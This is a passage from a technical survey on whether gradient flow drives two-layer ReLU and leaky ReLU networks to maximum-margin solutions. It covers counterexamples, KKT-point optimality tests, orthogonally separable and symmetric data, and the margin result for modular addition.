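For the tangent kernel, Telgarsky moves each random neuron towards those of the four directions that lie in the same half of space as the neuron. An input $x$ in which both relevant entries are positive benefits from neurons that move towards $(1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and loses from those that move the opposite way. Only neurons active on $x$ count. Because $x$ is nearly perpendicular to $(1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ in high dimensions, these neurons split almost evenly between the two groups, with an imbalance of order $1/\sqrt d$. Multiplying the imbalance by the inner product $\sqrt{2/d}$ gives a margin of order $1/d$, and Telgarsky proves

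$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{50d}.$$

A larger order is impossible because it would contradict a lower bound by Wei and colleagues on the number of examples that kernel methods need.

These bounds on test error scale like $1/(n\gamma^2)$, up to logarithms. To reach a test error of $\epsilon$, a network with the tangent-kernel margin therefore needs about $d^2/\epsilon$ examples, and one with the global margin needs about $d/\epsilon$. Telgarsky's gradient-flow theorem gives the $d^2/\epsilon$ rate at a particular moment in training. For all later times, it guarantees only a smaller margin, which gives a rate of $d^4/\epsilon$.

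He also proved the $d^2/\epsilon$ rate for stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss and one fresh example per step. The theorem shows that the best iterate has low test error but gives no bound on its margin. The required width is of order $1/\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^2$ up to logarithms, compared with $1/\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^8$ in earlier proofs.

Other methods make different trade-offs. Barak and colleagues take one gradient step on a large batch to identify the relevant entries, then train only the output layer. The table gives orders of magnitude and omits logarithmic factors.

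| Method | Width | Examples for test error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase gradient descent (Barak and colleagues) | constant | $d^4/\epsilon^2$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent (Telgarsky) | $d^2$ | $d^2/\epsilon$ |
| Gradient flow with fixed directions (Telgarsky) | $(128d)^{d/2}$ | $d/\epsilon$ |
| Gradient flow with added noise (Wei and colleagues) | infinite | $d/\epsilon$ |
| Gradient flow, assuming convergence (Chizat and Bach) | infinite | $d/\epsilon$ |

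In 20 dimensions, the formula above gives $\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}$ of about 0.079. The theorem for fixed directions then requires about $10^{35}$ neurons, with a failure parameter $\delta$ of 0.01. For 64 examples, the theorem for turning neurons requires about $3\times10^{13}$ neurons if $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}$ equals its lower bound of 0.001. That bound is loose. The construction behind it gives a value closer to 0.01, which still requires about $3\times10^{11}$ neurons.

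### How much neurons turn in practice

Telgarsky trained networks with 16 and 256 neurons on the same task, using 64 random examples in 20 dimensions and gradient descent with small steps. He tracked how far each neuron turned and how large it became. In the wider network, neurons turned less and differed more in size, consistently across runs. Telgarsky takes this as some justification for fixing the directions in his theorem, and describes training as *feature selection*, in which the network enlarges useful neurons that it already has.

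The runs only partly support that description. The neurons with the largest norms also turned the most, so fixing the directions stops the neurons that matter most to the output from turning. Of 256 random neurons, about 128 have the right output sign for a given reference direction, and in 20 dimensions there is roughly a 90% chance that none of them starts within 50 degrees of it. The theorem requires one within about 2 degrees. A trend between 16 and 256 neurons is also weak evidence about a network of $10^{35}$ neurons.

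Telgarsky's first open question is whether one can prove that neurons turn little on the parity task, which would give the global guarantee without fixing their directions. The potential argument would then have to tolerate small rotations, and he expects the general case to need "quite a few more ideas". He also asks whether the long initial phase in his proof for the logistic loss reflects real training, or whether large margins and useful features already appear during that phase. His third question is whether accepting a slightly smaller margin would allow a much narrower network, since his proofs all aim for a constant fraction of the best margin and need large width to reach it.

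## Networks that stop short of the largest margin, from 2021

Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow on a homogeneous network leads to a KKT point, but they left open whether that point is even a local maximum of the margin. Vardi and colleagues showed that it need not be. With positive probability over the random start, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network can converge to a point that has networks with larger margins arbitrarily close to it. For some other architectures, they proved that gradient flow always reaches the global maximum. None of the counterexamples contradicts the 2020 theorem, because each violates at least one of its conditions.

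### The answer for each architecture

A solution of the margin problem is a local optimum if no nearby weight vector is shorter and still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Vardi and colleagues consider fully connected networks, sparse networks (which lack some connections), and networks in which several connections share one weight, as in a convolutional layer. They assume, as before, that the loss falls below 1 at some time.

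In the table, "not always local" means that for some dataset and some initial weights, gradient flow ends at a KKT point that is not a local optimum. Fully connected networks count as a special case of sparse ones.

| Network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | global | not always local |
| Two layers, sparse | not always local | not always local |
| Two layers, sparse, no hidden neuron ends with zero input weights | global | not always local |
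| Two layers, sparse, no hidden neuron ends with a zero input on any example | global | local, not always global |
| Two layers, shared weights, no zero inputs | not always local | not always local |
| Three or more layers, fully connected | global | not always local |
| Three or more layers, sparse, no zero inputs | not always local | not always local |

Fully connected linear networks reach the largest margin at every depth because their layers align. In the limit, all $m$ layers have the same norm $C$, and their product is the shortest linear classifier with margins of at least 1, which has length $C^m$. In any other such network with margins of at least 1, the product of the layers is at least that long, so the product of their norms is also at least $C^m$. By the AM-GM inequality, the squared norms then sum to at least $mC^2$, which is the sum in the limit.

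### A ReLU network with a better network next to it

The ReLU counterexample has two inputs, $x_1 = (1, \tfrac14)$ and $x_2 = (-1, \tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. They are 152 degrees apart, a little more than in the earlier two-input example. The network has two neurons with input weights $a_1, a_2$ and output weights $b_1, b_2$. At the start, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, and the second is inactive on both.

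The second neuron outputs zero on both inputs and has zero slope there, so its weights never change. The first neuron has to classify both examples alone. Both inputs push its vertical coordinate up. If it leans to the right, $x_1$ has the larger margin and hence the smaller share in the gradient, so the horizontal push is to the left. The horizontal coordinate therefore stays between zero and its initial value while the vertical one grows without bound. After division by the norm, the second neuron vanishes. Rescaled so that both margins equal 1, the limit is

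$$a_1 = (0, 2),\quad b_1 = 2,\quad a_2 = (0,0),\quad b_2 = 0,$$

with a squared norm of 8.

Now take a small $\epsilon > 0$ and change the weights to

$$a_1 = \big(\tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\, 2 - 2\epsilon\big),\quad b_1 = 2,\quad a_2 = \big(-\sqrt{2\epsilon},\, 0\big),\quad b_2 = \sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

The first neuron outputs 1 on $x_1$ and $1 - 2\epsilon$ on $x_2$. The second is active only on $x_2$, where it adds the missing $2\epsilon$, so both margins are still 1. Shortening the first neuron reduces the squared norm by about $8\epsilon$ and adding the second increases it by $4\epsilon$, so the total falls to $8 - 4\epsilon + \tfrac{17}{4}\epsilon^2$.

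The KKT conditions do not detect this improvement because they are first-order. The weights move a distance of about $2\sqrt\epsilon$, and the gain of $4\epsilon$ is the square of that distance. The best network has one neuron along each input and a squared norm of 3.88. Its normalised margin is 0.258, about twice the 0.125 that gradient flow reaches.

Vardi and colleagues point out that standard random initialisation produces such a start with constant probability, and that the result still holds after small changes to the inputs. However, the probability is only about 0.6% when directions and signs are uniformly random, counting both ways of assigning the roles. The probability is low because a neuron is active on both inputs only if its direction falls within a 28-degree range, and inactive on both only if it falls within the opposite range.

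### Zero neurons, kinks and shared weights

The second neuron matters because it ends at zero. For a neuron with $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, the KKT condition reduces to $0 = 0$, so it holds for any data, even when adding a small neuron in a new direction could improve the margin.

The same failure occurs in linear networks if they are sparse. In a *diagonal* network, each hidden neuron sees only one input coordinate. Suppose the only training example is $x = (1, 2)$ with label $+1$, and both weights start at 1 on the path through the first coordinate and at 0 on the path through the second. The second path never receives a gradient. Scaled to margin 1, the limit has a squared norm of 2, whereas the second path alone could reach that margin with a squared norm of 1. This starting point is special, since random weights are never exactly zero.

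In two-layer linear networks without shared weights, gradient flow can miss the largest margin only if some neuron is zero in the limit. The margins are linear in the products $u_j = b_j a_j$, and the smallest squared norm of weights that produce given products is $2\sum_j\|u_j\|$, which is convex. If no $u_j$ is zero, the KKT conditions for the weights imply those of this convex problem, so the limit is a global optimum.

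The argument fails for ReLU networks because of the kink at zero. Vardi and colleagues place four inputs at $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, all with label $+1$, and start one neuron along each. Each neuron is exactly at the kink for its two neighbouring inputs, and their pulls on it cancel. The flow therefore keeps the neurons on the axes, and the limit has a squared norm of 8. Rotating all four neurons slightly in the same direction makes each one contribute to a neighbour's margin, so the squared norm can fall at first order. The KKT conditions still hold because they allow any slope between 0 and 1 at a kink, including slopes for which this improvement does not appear. The limit is also fragile, because a neuron that starts slightly off its axis is active on only one neighbour, which pulls it further away.

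If no hidden neuron has a zero input on any example, small changes to the weights cannot switch a neuron on or off. Near the limit, the network behaves like a linear one, and the limit is a local optimum. It need not be a global optimum, because a network with a different pattern of active neurons may have a larger margin.

Shared weights can keep gradient flow from reaching the largest margin even without zeros or kinks. In one example, a single filter with weights $(0, 1)$ is applied to two mirror-image patches of an input. The flow preserves the symmetry, but tilting the filter while strengthening one patch's output weight and weakening the other's gives a solution with a smaller norm.

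### Three or more layers

Depth creates a different problem for sparse networks. If a diagonal network with $m$ layers is trained on the single example $x = (1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and all weights start at 1, then by symmetry each of the two paths ends up contributing half of the output. A path that contributes an amount $p$ needs a squared norm of at least $m\,p^{2/m}$. For $m = 2$ this is proportional to $p$, so every split between the paths needs the same total squared norm. For $m \ge 3$ it is concave in $p$, so the even split needs the largest total. With three layers and an output of 1, the even split needs 3.78, while a single path needs 3. Shifting the output slightly towards either path lowers the squared norm, so the limit isn't a local optimum, even though all weights and inputs are nonzero.

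Vardi and colleagues also proved a weaker positive result. In a linear network of any depth, even with shared weights, each layer of the limit is the shortest possible given the other layers, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once. Even this can fail for ReLU networks. In the four-input example, rotating the first layer alone is enough to improve the solution. But if the relevant neurons have nonzero inputs, each layer is at least locally optimal given the others.

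### Stationary points that survive in wider networks

Adding neurons does not remove these points. *Embedding Principle* (2021) showed that if the gradient of the loss is zero in a narrow network, splitting neurons in a suitable way gives a wider network whose gradient is also zero. This holds for any data, loss and activation. Once a homogeneous network classifies every example correctly, however, the gradient of the exponential loss is never zero, because scaling up the weights raises every margin. The relevant stationary points are then those of the margin problem, and Zhang and colleagues extended the principle to them in 2025.

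Their general theorem concerns a linear map $T$ from the weights of a small homogeneous network to those of a larger one. $T$ turns KKT points into KKT points on every dataset exactly when it has two properties:

- The larger network with weights $T\theta$ has the same output as the smaller one with weights $\theta$, on every input.
- The gradient of the larger network's output is $T$ applied to the gradient of the smaller network's output, up to a positive factor.

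Neuron splitting, which scales both weights of copy $j$ by $c_j$, has both properties if the activation is homogeneous of degree 1, as ReLU is. Copy $j$ contributes a fraction $c_j^2$ of the original neuron's output and squared norm, and these fractions sum to one. The construction works in any hidden layer of a deep network and can be repeated. The same calculation works for squared ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, so using a smoother activation does not remove these points either.

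Splitting a neuron preserves stationarity but not necessarily optimality. On the inputs $(\pm1, \tfrac14)$, the best one-neuron network has its neuron on the vertical axis. Splitting that neuron with coefficients 1 and 0 adds a zero neuron and gives the limit described above, which is not a local optimum. Splitting it with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 gives two nonzero neurons that are active on both inputs. By the result on nonzero inputs, this network is a local optimum, but its margin is half the largest possible.

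Such local optima become easier to leave as the network widens. If $k$ equal neurons share the vertical axis, each has a length of order $1/\sqrt k$, and turning just one of them sideways allows a larger margin. With a million neurons, the better network is only about 0.003 away from the local optimum, whose weights have norm 2.8. In the infinite-width limit the distance is zero, which agrees with the fact that the problem is convex over distributions of neurons.

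The points short of the largest margin therefore matter only if gradient flow reaches them. A wide network that starts as a split copy of a small one follows the small network's path, but its neurons start in no more directions than the small network has neurons.

A network with many neurons is unlikely to end on the vertical axis if each neuron starts with balanced layers and a random direction and sign. If some neuron with a positive output weight is active on exactly one of the two inputs, it turns towards that input. For the network to end on the axis, the two examples would need equal shares in the gradient on average, and that neuron would then gain mass about twice as fast as the neurons on the axis. The network can therefore end there only if it has no such neuron. The probability of having none is about $0.58^k$ for $k$ neurons, or 33% for two neurons, 0.4% for ten and 0.002% for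 twenty. Telgarsky's escape result similarly rules out some KKT points of very small margin, for more general data.

### Three added examples that mislead a network of any width

Gradient flow from a random start does not always reach the largest margin. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied leaky ReLU networks, whose activation $\varphi$ leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They proved that gradient flow from small weights reaches the largest margin on linearly separable data with a certain symmetry. They also showed that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can prevent this.

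Let $w_*$ be the direction of the dataset's maximum-margin linear classifier and $w_\perp$ a unit vector perpendicular to it. The extra examples all have label $+1$:

$$H\,w_*, \qquad \epsilon\,w_* + K\,w_\perp, \qquad \epsilon\,w_* - K\,w_\perp,$$

with $H$ and $K$ large and $\epsilon$ small. A network of $m$ neurons starts with balanced Gaussian weights. With probability $1 - 2^{-m}$, if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow converges in direction to the function $\tfrac12\varphi(w_*\cdot x)$. This is a single leaky ReLU neuron, so its decision boundary is flat, and its margin is not the largest possible.

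The proof follows the neurons through three stages.

1. While the weights are tiny, all outputs are close to zero and every example has nearly the same share in the gradient. The distant example $H\,w_*$ dominates, so neurons with positive output weights turn towards roughly $w_*$ and the others towards roughly $-w_*$.
2. The two groups grow exponentially at different rates. Because the distant example has a positive label, it pulls at full strength on the positive neurons and only at strength $\alpha$ on the negative ones. If one rate is twice the other, the positive neurons grow by a factor of a million while the negative ones grow by a factor of a thousand. The smaller the initial weights, the more lopsided the network becomes.
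3. The network now behaves like a single neuron and converges to the largest margin that one neuron can reach. The other two extra examples are the closest to the boundary, and by symmetry they keep the neuron pointing along $w_*$.

A small instance shows how much margin this loses. Take the original examples $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, 0)$ with label $-1$, and set $\alpha = 0.5$, $H = 40$, $K = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, which satisfy the theorem's conditions. The single neuron along the first axis has a margin of 0.1 per unit of mass, set by the examples $(0.1, \pm1)$. Two positive neurons of equal mass, at 60 degrees on either side of the axis, have a margin of 0.25.

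Despite its smaller margin, this classifier may well predict new cases better than the two-neuron network if a linear rule produced the labels. Its boundary is flat and matches that of the maximum-margin linear classifier for the original data, whereas the two-neuron network's boundary is bent.

Lyu and colleagues also describe a KKT point for ordinary ReLU networks that is not a global optimum, but Vardi and colleagues note that gradient flow cannot reach it from any initialization.

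### Which conditions of the 2020 theorem fail

The table checks each counterexample against three conditions of the theorem of Chizat and Bach.

| Counterexample | Infinite width | Full support | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU neurons, inputs $(\pm1, \tfrac14)$ | no | no | no |
| Four ReLU neurons on the axes | no | no | no |
| Two-layer diagonal linear network | no | no | yes |
| One shared linear filter | no | no | yes |
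| Diagonal linear network with three or more layers | no | no | yes, but the degree is not 2 |
| Copies of one squared ReLU neuron | possible | no | yes |
| Leaky ReLU network with three added examples | no | no | no |

All of these examples lack full support, and this is what causes the failure with two ReLU neurons. Smoothness would not fix it, because with squared ReLU and the same start, the second neuron would still never move and the first would still have to handle both inputs alone. In the four-neuron example, however, the kinks matter because they allow the KKT conditions to hold even though the margin can be improved.

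No finite network has full support in the strict sense, but Chizat and Bach's corollary covers finite networks whose initial neurons approach a fixed distribution with full support as the width grows. The corollary guarantees a nearly maximal margin only beyond some unknown width, so a counterexample with two or four neurons does not contradict it.

The leaky ReLU example holds at every width, and its success probability rises with the number of neurons. It does not contradict the corollary, because the limits are taken in a different order. Lyu and colleagues fix the width and the random draw, and then make the initial weights small enough. The largest initial size that their proof allows shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$, and exponentially in the time the slowest neuron takes to turn towards its final direction. A wider network is likely to contain a slower neuron, so the initial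 weights do not approach a fixed distribution of the kind that the corollary needs. An infinitely wide network with full support has neurons near the better directions at every finite time. Since leaky ReLU has a kink, neither theorem determines what a wide leaky ReLU network does on these data when its weights start at an ordinary size.

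## Data on which narrow networks reach the largest margin, from 2021

When Lyu and colleagues add three examples to a dataset, a leaky ReLU network of any width fails to reach the largest margin. On other data, networks with a few neurons do reach it, and the proofs require neither full support nor dual convergence. Some proofs follow the neurons from very small initial weights and show that they turn towards good directions before the loss has fallen noticeably. Others show that no poor KKT points exist for the data, so every network that fits the data ends at the largest margin.

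### How neurons align before the loss falls

Suppose every neuron starts with balanced layers and a length of order $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. As in the case of the three added examples, all training examples then have nearly equal shares in the gradient until the neurons have grown. Write a neuron's input weights as $a = ru$, with $u$ of length 1, and its output weight as $b = sr$, with $s = \pm1$. For the logistic loss, early training follows

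$$\frac{d}{dt}\log r = s\,G(u), \qquad \dot u = s\,\nabla_{\mathbb S}G(u), \qquad G(u) = \tfrac12\sum_i y_i\max(0,\, u\cdot x_i).$$

The function $G$ corresponds to the shared potential in a wide network, but it does not change over time. Neurons with positive output weights ascend $G$, those with negative output weights descend it, and no neuron affects another.

A neuron's turning speed does not depend on its length, but growing from a length of order $\epsilon$ to an ordinary length takes a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Starting at a length of $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-3}$ therefore doubles the time available for turning, during which the loss hardly changes. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, call this period the alignment phase. The neurons grow to a length of at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$ during it.

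A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every example never moves. The others end up near a local maximum or minimum of $G$, as Maennel and colleagues argued in 2018. *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation* (Wang and Pilanci, 2021) corrected a proof in that work that did not account for neurons becoming active on new examples as they turn.

Alignment helps only if $G$ has no poor local maxima. In the example with two inputs 140 degrees apart, their bisector is a poor local maximum, so a small initialization does not help a network whose active positive neurons all start near it.

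### Orthogonally separable data

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, call a dataset orthogonally separable if $x_i\cdot x_j > 0$ for any two examples with the same label and $x_i\cdot x_j \le 0$ for any two with different labels. This condition is much stronger than linear separability. The two inputs 140 degrees apart fail it because they share a label but have a negative inner product.

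The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width $m$, with both layers trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. The neurons start small and balanced, with random directions. The theorem also assumes that the support vectors of each class span the input space, and it holds for almost all datasets of this kind.

Let $w_+$ be the shortest vector with $w_+\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every positive example, and $w_-$ the shortest with $w_-\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every negative one. After division by the squared weight norm, the network converges to

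$$c_+\max(0,\, w_+\cdot x) \;-\; c_-\max(0,\, w_-\cdot x),$$

with constants $c_+, c_- \ge 0$. Each neuron ends up along $w_+$ or $w_-$, or its share of the norm vanishes. Two neurons could therefore replace the whole network.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take a neuron with a positive output weight that is inactive on some positive example $x_j$. Turning it towards $x_j$ raises its inner product with every positive example and with no negative one, so $G$ increases. Turning it away from a negative example that activates it also raises $G$. A maximum of $G$ must therefore be active on all positive examples and on no negative one, and there is only one such maximum.
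2. A neuron that reaches this region stays there. Its velocity is a positive combination of the positive examples, which raises its inner products with positive examples and never raises those with negative ones.
3. From then on, each example activates only neurons of its own class. The network has split into two linear networks that don't influence each other, and known results for linear networks give the limit of each.

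Phuong and Lampert prove that the theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$ for a network of $m$ neurons, but this bound ensures only that some neuron stays active. To classify the data, the network needs an active neuron for each class. A neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on a given positive example stays active on it, and the same is true of a neuron with a negative output weight and a negative example. With random signs, a neuron has probability 1/4 of being each kind, so the network has both kinds with probability at least $1 - 2(3/4)^m + (1/2)^m$, which is 89% for ten neurons and 99.4% for twenty.

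Phuong and Lampert trained a network with 100 neurons on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent and small initial weights. The matrix of input weights ended with only two singular values visibly above zero, as the theorem predicts. Most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with their predicted direction. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so the runs are stronger evidence that the neurons cluster than that they reach the exact predicted directions. A four-layer residual network behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover it.

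### A test for stationary points

Phuong and Lampert describe the limit but do not prove that its margin is the largest possible. Wang and Pilanci give a way to test whether it is. On a finite dataset, a ReLU neuron has only finitely many patterns of active and inactive examples, and its output is linear in its weights within each pattern. The margin problem is therefore equivalent to a finite convex programme with two weight vectors per pattern. The programme is mainly useful for proofs, since the bound on the number of patterns is about $4\times10^{15}$ for 100 examples in 10 dimensions.

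Let $\lambda_i$ be the multipliers of a KKT point of the network's margin problem. Every nonzero neuron in the network has a score of exactly 1 in absolute value when the $\lambda_i$ serve as the shares. Wang and Pilanci prove that the KKT point is optimal for the convex programme if and only if no other direction scores higher:

$$\Big|\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \max(0,\, u\cdot x_i)\Big| \;\le\; 1 \quad\text{for every } u \text{ of length } 1.$$

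The bisector network fails this test. Its multipliers are both 1.46, so a neuron along either input scores 1.46.

Orthogonally separable data pass the test if the KKT point has one neuron active on all positive examples and another active on all negative ones. The KKT conditions then imply that the sum of $\lambda_i x_i$ over the positive examples has length at most 1. A positive neuron in any other direction is active on some subset of these examples, and negative examples can only lower its score, so its score is at most the length of the sum over that subset. Since all inner products within a class are positive, leaving out examples shortens the sum, so the score is at most 1. The same argument applies to the negative class.

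Alignment produces the two neurons, and gradient flow converges to a KKT point by Lyu and Li's theorem. Wang and Pilanci conclude that gradient flow reaches the global maximum margin from almost every sufficiently small balanced initialization. Their proof requires a suitable neuron for each class at initialization, which a very narrow network may lack.

They prove that, given the same two neurons, the test also works for *spike-free* data, meaning data on which a linear neuron of length at most 1 can reproduce the training outputs of any ReLU neuron of length 1. Mutually perpendicular inputs are spike-free.

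### Neural collapse and the split between classes

The limit on orthogonally separable data also explains a form of neural collapse. Min and colleagues assume that inner products between examples are above a positive constant within a class and below a negative constant across classes. They also assume that the network starts small and balanced, with at least one usable neuron per class. In the limit, the hidden-layer outputs for each class lie along a single line, and the lines for different classes are perpendicular. The lengths of the outputs still depend on the input, so the outputs for a class do not collapse to a single point.

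Their formulas also give the margin. Let $\gamma_+$ be the largest margin that a single vector of length 1 can give to all positive examples, and $\gamma_-$ the corresponding margin for the negative class. Gradient flow divides the squared weight norm between the classes in proportion to $1/\gamma_+$ and $1/\gamma_-$, which gives a normalised margin of

$$\frac{1}{2\,(1/\gamma_+ + 1/\gamma_-)}.$$

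For $\gamma_+ = 0.8$ and $\gamma_- = 0.2$, the harder negative class receives 80% of the squared norm and the margin is 0.08. By Wang and Pilanci's argument, this is the global maximum.

Min and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes with the cross-entropy loss, but under stronger conditions. Each neuron must lean towards one class at the start, and the data must be more tightly clustered. For three classes with inputs of equal length, inputs of the same class must lie within about 35 degrees of each other. They believe this condition comes from their proof technique and isn't needed in practice.

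### Symmetric data and leaky ReLU networks

Lyu and colleagues replace the condition on angles with a symmetry condition. Their data are linearly separable, and for every example $x$ the training set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label. Anyone who believes a linear rule produced the labels can create this symmetry by adding the mirrored examples. The network has $m \ge 2$ leaky ReLU neurons, both layers train, and all weights start as independent Gaussians of scale $\sigma$.

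On such data, every network with the global maximum margin is linear. Replacing each neuron $(a, b)$ with two neurons, $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$, both scaled by $1/\sqrt2$, keeps the squared norm the same. The margin on each example becomes the average of the old margins on that example and its mirror image, so the smallest margin cannot fall. Since $\varphi(z) - \varphi(-z) = (1+\alpha)z$, the new network is linear. The best such network computes $\tfrac{1+\alpha}{4}\,w_*\cdot x$ at norm 1, where $w_*$ is the maximum-margin direction of a linear classifier.

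If $\sigma$ is small enough, gradient flow converges to this network with probability $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$ over the random draw. The proof has three phases.

1. *Alignment.* Mirrored examples combine so that $G$ becomes linear, $G(u) = u\cdot\tilde\mu$, where $\tilde\mu$ is a multiple of the average signed example. A linear function has one maximum on the sphere and no poor local ones. Near zero, each neuron obeys $\dot a = b\,\tilde\mu$ and $\dot b = a\cdot\tilde\mu$. The part of $a$ along $\tilde\mu$ grows exponentially, while the part perpendicular to $\tilde\mu$ stays constant. After growing by a factor of 10,000, a typical neuron points within about one part in 10,000 of $\tilde\mu$ or $-\tilde\mu$.
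2. *Two effective neurons.* The network is now nearly a split copy of a network with two neurons, one of each sign, and it follows that network's path for a long time.
3. *Convergence.* The two neurons turn from $\pm\tilde\mu$ to $\pm w_*$ and end with equal masses.

The argument fails only if all $m$ neurons join the same group in phase 1. A neuron's group depends on the sign of $a\cdot\tilde\mu/\|\tilde\mu\| + b$ at the start, and each sign is equally likely. The probability of failure is therefore $2\cdot2^{-m}$, which is 50% for two neurons and 0.2% for ten.

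Phase 3 requires extra care because phase 2 controls the path only up to a fixed time as $\sigma$ shrinks, while the theorem fixes $\sigma$ and lets time go to infinity. Lyu and colleagues handle this with a result for all homogeneous networks. If the weights are large and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin. Phase 2 brings the network close enough for this result to apply.

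Symmetry also keeps both groups of neurons alive, because $G(-u) = -G(u)$ means that positive neurons at $\tilde\mu$ and negative neurons at $-\tilde\mu$ grow at the same rate. The three added examples break this balance.

Even on symmetric data, some KKT points have curved decision boundaries and smaller margins. Lyu and Li's theorem is therefore not enough, and the proof has to follow gradient flow's path from initialization. The theorem it proves shows that a threshold for $\sigma$ exists but gives no usable value for it.

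### Nearly orthogonal data

The starting point does not matter at all in a result by Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. Their inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, and the labels are arbitrary. For $n$ inputs of equal length $\ell$, the condition is

$$|x_i\cdot x_j| \;\le\; \frac{\alpha^3\ell^2}{3n} \quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

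Random Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition if the dimension is of order $n^2$, up to logarithms, but the constant is large. With 100 examples and $\alpha = 0.5$, no inner product may exceed $1/2400$ of the squared length, which requires roughly $10^8$ dimensions.

Only the input weights are trained. Each output weight stays at $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, with at least one neuron of each sign, so the network is homogeneous of degree 1 in the trained weights. Frei and colleagues prove that, from any initial weights, the loss eventually falls far enough for Lyu and Li's theorem to apply, and that the margin problem has exactly one KKT point. A network with the largest margin exists and must be a KKT point, so this one KKT point has the largest margin.

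The main step is a bound on the multipliers, $1/(2\ell^2) < \lambda_i < 3/(2\alpha^2\ell^2)$. At a KKT point, each neuron is a combination of the training inputs with coefficients $\lambda_i$, up to signs and slopes. Its inner product with $x_i$ contains a term from $x_i$ itself, which is larger than $\alpha/2$, and terms from the other inputs, which add up to less than $\alpha/2$, so the $x_i$ term determines the sign. All positive neurons therefore have the same activation pattern, and all negative neurons have the opposite one. With these patterns fixed, the problem is convex.

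Gradient flow here maximises the network's own margin, measured against the norm of its trainable weights. This margin differs from the variation-norm margin $\gamma_1$ of the 2020 theorem because its value depends on the proportion of positive and negative neurons. It also differs from the margin of the best linear classifier. The trained network has a flat decision boundary, but the corresponding linear classifier is only guaranteed a fraction $(\kappa + \alpha)/2$ of the best linear margin, where $\kappa$ is the square root of the ratio of the smaller to the larger group of neurons. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee is 75% with groups of equal size and 42% with a ratio of one to nine.

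Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, studied the same kind of data with finite step sizes and small initial weights. They proved that all examples approach the same normalised margin, for both ReLU and leaky ReLU. Equal margins alone do not guarantee that the shared margin is the largest possible. For leaky ReLU, they also showed that the limit is a KKT point, but only by assuming that the weights converge in direction.

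### Modular addition, where the largest margin has a formula

In the experiments described so far, the largest possible margin was mostly unknown. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues found tasks for which they could calculate it exactly.

The main task is addition modulo a prime $p$. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has $p$ outputs, one for each possible answer. The margin on an example is the correct output minus the largest wrong one. A hidden neuron has three weight vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ with $p$ entries each, and contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2\,w_c$ to output $c$. The training set contains all $p^2$ pairs, so the result concerns how the network represents addition, not how it predicts new cases.

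The network has degree 3, and Morwani and colleagues measure its size by the $L_{2,3}$ norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed neuron lengths. Bounding this norm limits the sum of the cubed lengths, just as bounding the variation norm limits the sum of the neurons' masses. The Euclidean norm would favour concentrating all the weight in one neuron, since splitting a neuron into two equal copies at the same Euclidean norm reduces their combined output to 71% of the original.

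For a width of at least $4(p-1)$, the largest normalised margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

In every network that attains the largest margin, each neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency, and every one of the $(p-1)/2$ possible frequencies occurs in some neuron.

The proof uses the same kind of upper bound as the dual variables. Since the task is symmetric, Morwani and colleagues give all $p^2$ examples equal weight and compare the correct output with the average of the wrong ones. The result is a sum over neurons, so they can optimise each neuron separately. A neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies of products of three Fourier coefficients, one each from $u$, $v$ and $w$. At a fixed norm, this sum is largest when $u$, $v$ and $w$ all use the same single frequency.

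A network needs all frequencies to reach the largest margin because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. A network with one frequency $\zeta$ produces outputs proportional to $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$, and for $p = 71$ the closest wrong answer gets 0.996 times the output of the correct one. Summing over all frequencies gives every wrong answer the same output, and the margin at equal norm is about 260 times larger.

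A network can solve the task without using all frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with random phases adds correctly with any choice of nonzero frequencies. Using all of them is therefore a sign of the largest margin.

Morwani and colleagues also study sparse parity with any number of relevant signs, and the composition of elements in certain finite groups. The table shows the results of their formulas for the cases they trained. Margins in different rows cannot be compared because the networks and norms differ.

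| Task | Activation | Norm | Sufficient width | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | square | $L_{2,3}$ | 280 | 0.00046 |
| Parity of 4 signs out of 10 | fourth power | $L_{2,5}$ | 8 | 0.61 |
| Composing permutations of five objects | square | $L_{2,3}$ | 1,190 | 0.00013 |

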